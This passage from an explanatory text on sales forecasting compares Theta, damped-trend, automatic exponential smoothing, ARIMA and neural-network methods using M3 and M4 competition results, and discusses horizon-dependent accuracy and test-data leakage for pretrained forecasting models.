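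Fiorucci and colleagues also tested the effect of the halving by changing nothing else. They kept simple smoothing with a constant monthly addition, but chose that addition by minimising the squared one-step errors instead of using an arbitrary half of the regression slope. The average error on the monthly series rose from 13.87% to 15.06%.

The result depends on the measure. By MASE, the two versions tied at 0.86. Fiorucci and colleagues attribute the difference to a few very large errors in which the actual value was far above the forecast, which sMAPE penalizes heavily. These errors probably came from series that were falling when the forecast was made, because a steep downward line soon approaches or falls below zero.

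A variant of the Theta method chooses θ for each series and updates the regression every month. The forecast keeps a share of the regression slope equal to 1 − 1/θ, which is none at θ = 1 and two-thirds at θ = 3. The best θ was 2 or less for 58% of all 3,003 series, so their forecasts kept at most half the slope. For 31% it was above 3. On monthly data, this variant reduced the average error only slightly, from 13.83% with the standard Theta method to 13.74%.

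### Automatic selection

With Theta or the damped trend, the forecaster uses the same method for every series. A program can instead choose a model for each series, and the best-known program that does this grew out of the state-space work of Hyndman and colleagues. It chooses among 24 models, including additive Holt-Winters. The models combine four kinds of trend (none, additive, damped additive and multiplicative), three kinds of seasonality (none, additive and multiplicative) and two kinds of error (additive and multiplicative).

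The program fits the candidates and keeps the one with the lowest value of a criterion called AICc, a version of Akaike's criterion adjusted for short series. For models with additive errors, leaving out terms that are the same for every candidate, the score is

n × ln(sum of squared one-step errors) + 2kn / (n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of months and k is the number of estimated quantities. For additive Holt-Winters, k is 17, which counts the sixteen numbers from the discussion of joint estimation and the standard deviation of the errors. Damping adds φ, so k becomes 18.

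With 60 months of data, the extra term for damping adds 4.1 to the criterion's penalty, so the program selects a damped trend over a straight line only if damping reduces the sum of squared errors by more than 6.6%. With 120 months, the threshold is 2.3%. On a steadily growing series, the choice between φ = 0.98 and φ = 1 changes the squared errors by only about 1%, so the program will often select the straight line.

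Seasonal terms must improve the fit more to be worth including. For the shortest monthly series in the M4 competition, which has 42 months, the twelve extra quantities must cut the sum of squared errors by at least 68%.

On the M3 monthly series, automatic selection had an error of 11.5% one month ahead, compared with 11.9% for the damped trend. At twelve months the damped trend was more accurate, with an error of 13.9% compared with 14.1% for automatic selection. This pattern might be expected because the program chooses models by one-step fit. Fiorucci and colleagues found that the program gave some kind of trend to 698 of the 1,428 monthly series.

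More detail by horizon is available for the 1,045 longest of these series, which have more than 80 months of data for fitting. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, give these errors:

| Method, 1,045 monthly series | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 8.24 | 9.30 | 9.80 | 10.92 |
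| Automatic ARIMA | 8.02 | 9.80 | 9.94 | 11.63 |
| Average of the two | 7.91 | 9.28 | 9.45 | 10.73 |
| Naive 2 | 10.65 | 11.55 | 10.78 | 12.38 |

ARIMA is slightly more accurate than exponential smoothing one month ahead, but its error is 0.7 percentage points higher a year ahead. At fifteen months, its error is 15.94%, against 13.87% for exponential smoothing. Averaging the two forecasts takes little extra work and is at least as accurate as either one at all four horizons.

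The longest series are also much easier to forecast. Over all 18 months, automatic smoothing has an average error of 11.17% on these 1,045 series and 14.14% on the full 1,428, so the 383 shorter series must have an average error of about 22%. A shop with four or five years of sales is more like the shorter series than the ones in the table, so the table probably understates the error the shop would get from each method.

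In *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) repeated an M3 test after removing the last month from every series, which moves the forecast origin back by one month. The Theta method's average error on the monthly series fell from 13.91% to 13.61%. One variant of Theta had led another by 0.18 points, but the two were level after the move. Differences of about 0.2 points between the damped trend, Theta and automatic selection could easily disappear with a different origin. Holt's deficit of 0.9 to 1.3 points at twelve months and beyond is harder to attribute to the choice of origin.

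In his 2005 review, Gardner called the research on choosing a method for each series "inconclusive". The M3 results support that. Choosing a method for each series is slightly more accurate than damping every trend at one month, but no more accurate at twelve.

### The M4 competition

M4, in 2018, had 100,000 series, of which 48,000 were monthly. The monthly series ranged from 42 to 2,794 months long, and the organisers again held back 18 months. The full report, *The M4 Competition*, covers 61 forecasting methods. The organisers' benchmarks included simple smoothing, Holt's method, the damped trend and the average of the three. The organisers ran these on data they had seasonally adjusted with ratios, so the seasonality in these benchmarks is again multiplicative.

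Castle and colleagues entered their own method. It averages two forecasts that both shrink the estimated growth, then refits a model to the history and the forecasts together. Its average error on the monthly series was 12.78% over the 18 months.

To see how much of such a result comes from shrinking the trend, they also tested a very plain method afterwards. It takes the average monthly change over the whole history, halves it, and extends that from the last observation with one small correction for the latest error. Its monthly error in M4 was 13.21%, only 0.4 points worse. The average monthly change depends on nothing but the two ends of the series, since all the changes in between cancel:

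average change = (last value − first value) / (number of months − 1)

For the shop, the estimated slope is 350 / 35, or 10, and the forecast grows by half that, 5 a month, as with Theta. The estimate is crude, and an unusual first or last month would distort it. If sales vary with a standard deviation of 50, the slope's standard error is 2.0 a month, compared with 0.8 for a regression line. Halving the slope also halves its standard error.

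The plain method worked on logarithms for about 98% of the monthly series. Its rule compares how variable the changes are in the original units and in logarithms, and is deliberately biased towards logarithms because they forecast better. Growth and seasonal swings in most of these series are therefore better described as percentages than as fixed amounts. Logarithms also reduced the Theta method's average error on M3's monthly series from 13.91% to 13.57%. Additive Holt-Winters can be run on logarithms for data like these, which makes its seasonal swings proportional. The trend then grows by a constant percentage, so an undamped forecast overshoots by even more when growth stops.

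They also tried to protect forecasts against a sudden break at the forecast origin. Their correction averages the latest one-step error and the error from the target's calendar month a year earlier, limits the result to two standard deviations, and adds half of it to next month's forecast. This helped with yearly, quarterly, daily and hourly data, but on monthly data the gains and losses were about equal. Chatfield's correction for runs of errors had done better, but it was used on series that showed such runs.

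Halving the slope makes forecasts less accurate when growth lasts, especially when it is fast. Castle and colleagues simulated 10,000 yearly series that grow at a steady average rate but sometimes jump to a new level, and forecast them six years ahead. When growth averaged about 1% a year, the Theta method, which halves the slope, had an error of 13.6%, and the plain method on logarithms had an error of 13.0%. With growth of about 5%, the errors were 22.4% and 16.6%. These series are yearly and have breaks in the level, not the slope, so the results don't show how the methods perform when a trend flattens.

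Slawek Smyl's winning entry in M4 replaced the straight-line trend with a recurrent neural network, a program that reads the months in order and carries a summary of them forward. The entry kept exponential smoothing for each series' level and seasonal pattern, with updating equations much like those of Holt and Winters. Smyl trained one network on many series together, so a trend that flattened in one series could affect the forecast for another. The second-placed entry also learned across series, but used machine learning only to decide how much weight to give each of several statistical forecasts. Most entries based on machine learning alone did worse than the statistical methods.

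### Networks fitted to one series at a time

A neural network forecasts a series by passing its recent monthly values through layers of weighted sums and simple curved functions. Training adjusts the weights until the forecast errors are small. Unlike Holt-Winters, the network has no built-in level, slope or seasonal terms, so it has to learn any such pattern from the data.

The one automatic neural network in the M3 competition had an error of 14.6% at twelve months, close to that of Holt's method and 0.7 percentage points worse than the damped trend. A later contest on a subset of M3's monthly series compared 22 neural-network and related methods with 11 statistical ones. None of the networks beat Theta, which had an average error of 14.9% over 18 months, and only one beat the damped trend's 15.9%.

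In 2018, Spyros Makridakis and his colleagues ran a broader test, comparing ten machine-learning methods with eight statistical ones on the 1,045 long monthly M3 series. They had read a journal article with remarkably accurate neural-network forecasts of stock prices, which ought to be close to unpredictable. They emailed two of its authors for details so that they could repeat the work, and decided to run their own comparison when neither replied.

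Makridakis and colleagues trained a separate network for each series and gave the standard networks at most the last five months as input. They used a linear output function, which has no upper limit, because a function with a limit can't forecast above the highest value the scaling allows and would eventually fail on a growing series.

At one month ahead, every machine-learning method did worse than every statistical method except Naive 2. Over longer horizons, the best machine-learning method still beat only Naive 2 on sMAPE, but on MASE it also beat simple smoothing and Holt's method.

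The errors by horizon explain more than these averages. This table uses the same 1,045 series as the previous one, and repeats automatic smoothing for comparison:

| Method | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network, one per series | 7.92 | 9.46 | 10.39 | 13.03 |
| Standard neural network, one per series | 7.98 | 9.47 | 10.56 | 13.23 |
| Automatic exponential smoothing | 8.24 | 9.30 | 9.80 | 10.92 |
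| 200 deep networks, trained on all series | 8.55 | 9.41 | 8.87 | 10.06 |

The single-series networks forecast the next month most accurately. By the sixth month they are 0.6 to 0.8 points behind exponential smoothing, and by the twelfth they are worse than the seasonal naive forecast, which scored 12.38%. They produce a twelve-month forecast by forecasting one month, treating the result as data, and repeating. Any error in how the network continues a recent movement therefore affects every later month, much as an error in Holt's slope does.

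### Networks trained on many series

The last row of the table shows the reversal. For the 2022 study, Makridakis and colleagues trained four types of deep (multilayer) neural network on all the series together. They trained each type 50 times from random starting weights and used the median of all 200 forecasts.

Exponential smoothing is still more accurate than the deep networks by 0.3 points at one month and 0.1 at three. The networks are better by 0.9 points at both six and twelve months, and at twelve their error is 8% lower. Compared with the average of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which is harder to beat, their error is 0.6 points higher at one month and 0.7 points lower at twelve. In this test, the older methods therefore remain as good as any for a planner who reorders every month, but not for one who commits to a year's stock.

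The gain came mainly from combining the networks' forecasts. Each type of deep network had an average error of 11.25% to 11.51% over 18 months, slightly worse than the 11.17% of exponential smoothing, while the median forecast of all 200 networks had an error of 10.41%. On all 1,428 monthly series, the combination averaged 13.07%, compared with 14.14% for exponential smoothing and 13.89% for Theta. N-BEATS, a separate deep-learning method, averaged 13.11% on the same series.

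The 200 networks also needed far more computing time than exponential smoothing, which took 34 minutes for the 1,045 series. The networks took more than 14 days, and choosing their settings beforehand took about 7,300 hours, or ten months. Hardware has improved since, and a company could spread that computing time over many series, but an owner with one shop has no reason to use the same method.

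The authors suggested that the pattern across horizons arises because exponential smoothing and ARIMA choose their constants to minimise one-step errors, while the deep networks learn from errors at all 18 horizons at once. To check this, they fitted Holt's method to the same series twice, once to minimise one-step errors and once to minimise the average error over 18 months. The one-step fit was more accurate for the next few months, lost its advantage at medium horizons, and was less accurate at the longest ones.

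The 2022 result suggests that, with seven or more years of data, it is worth trying to choose Holt-Winters smoothing constants separately for each horizon, at least for horizons of a year or longer. The organisers of the 1982 competition found no significant gain from doing this, but many of their series were shorter and so provided few long-horizon errors to fit.

Another possible explanation is that the networks learn from many series how trends usually fade, but one result counts against a simple version of this idea. The 2022 study also fitted a single linear regression across the series, which forecast each month from the previous 18. It was fitted to minimise one-step errors and used its own forecasts as inputs for later months. On the 1,428 monthly series its average error was 17.57%, worse than Naive 2 at 16.89%.

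Training on many series also creates a problem for the test, because a network may be trained on data later than the start of its forecast. Suppose a recession flattened sales in 2001, and one shop's fitting data end in 2000 while another's run to 2003. A network trained on both has been fitted to data from the recession before it forecasts the first shop's sales. Castle and colleagues raise this problem with M4, whose series cover different and undisclosed periods, and call such forecasts infeasible. Methods that use one series at a time, such as Holt-Winters, don't have this advantage. The published averages don't show how much of the deep networks' lead at twelve months comes from this advantage.

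Pretrained forecasting models go further in the same direction. Their makers train them once on a very large collection of series, and a user then applies them to a new series without fitting anything. Google's TimesFM-3, whose intervals stayed narrow on the simulated breaks in the previous section, is one example. The held-back months of the M3 data have been public since the competition, and the M4 organisers released theirs after the deadline. A pretrained model may therefore have been trained on those months, in which case a low error on them is closer to a fitting error than to a forecast error. Removing the test series from the training data may not fully solve this, because closely related series from the same years may remain.

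A fair comparison with automatic exponential smoothing would use months after the model's training data ended. It would also report results separately for series whose growth changed, because an average over 1,428 or 48,000 series mixes trends that lasted with trends that flattened.
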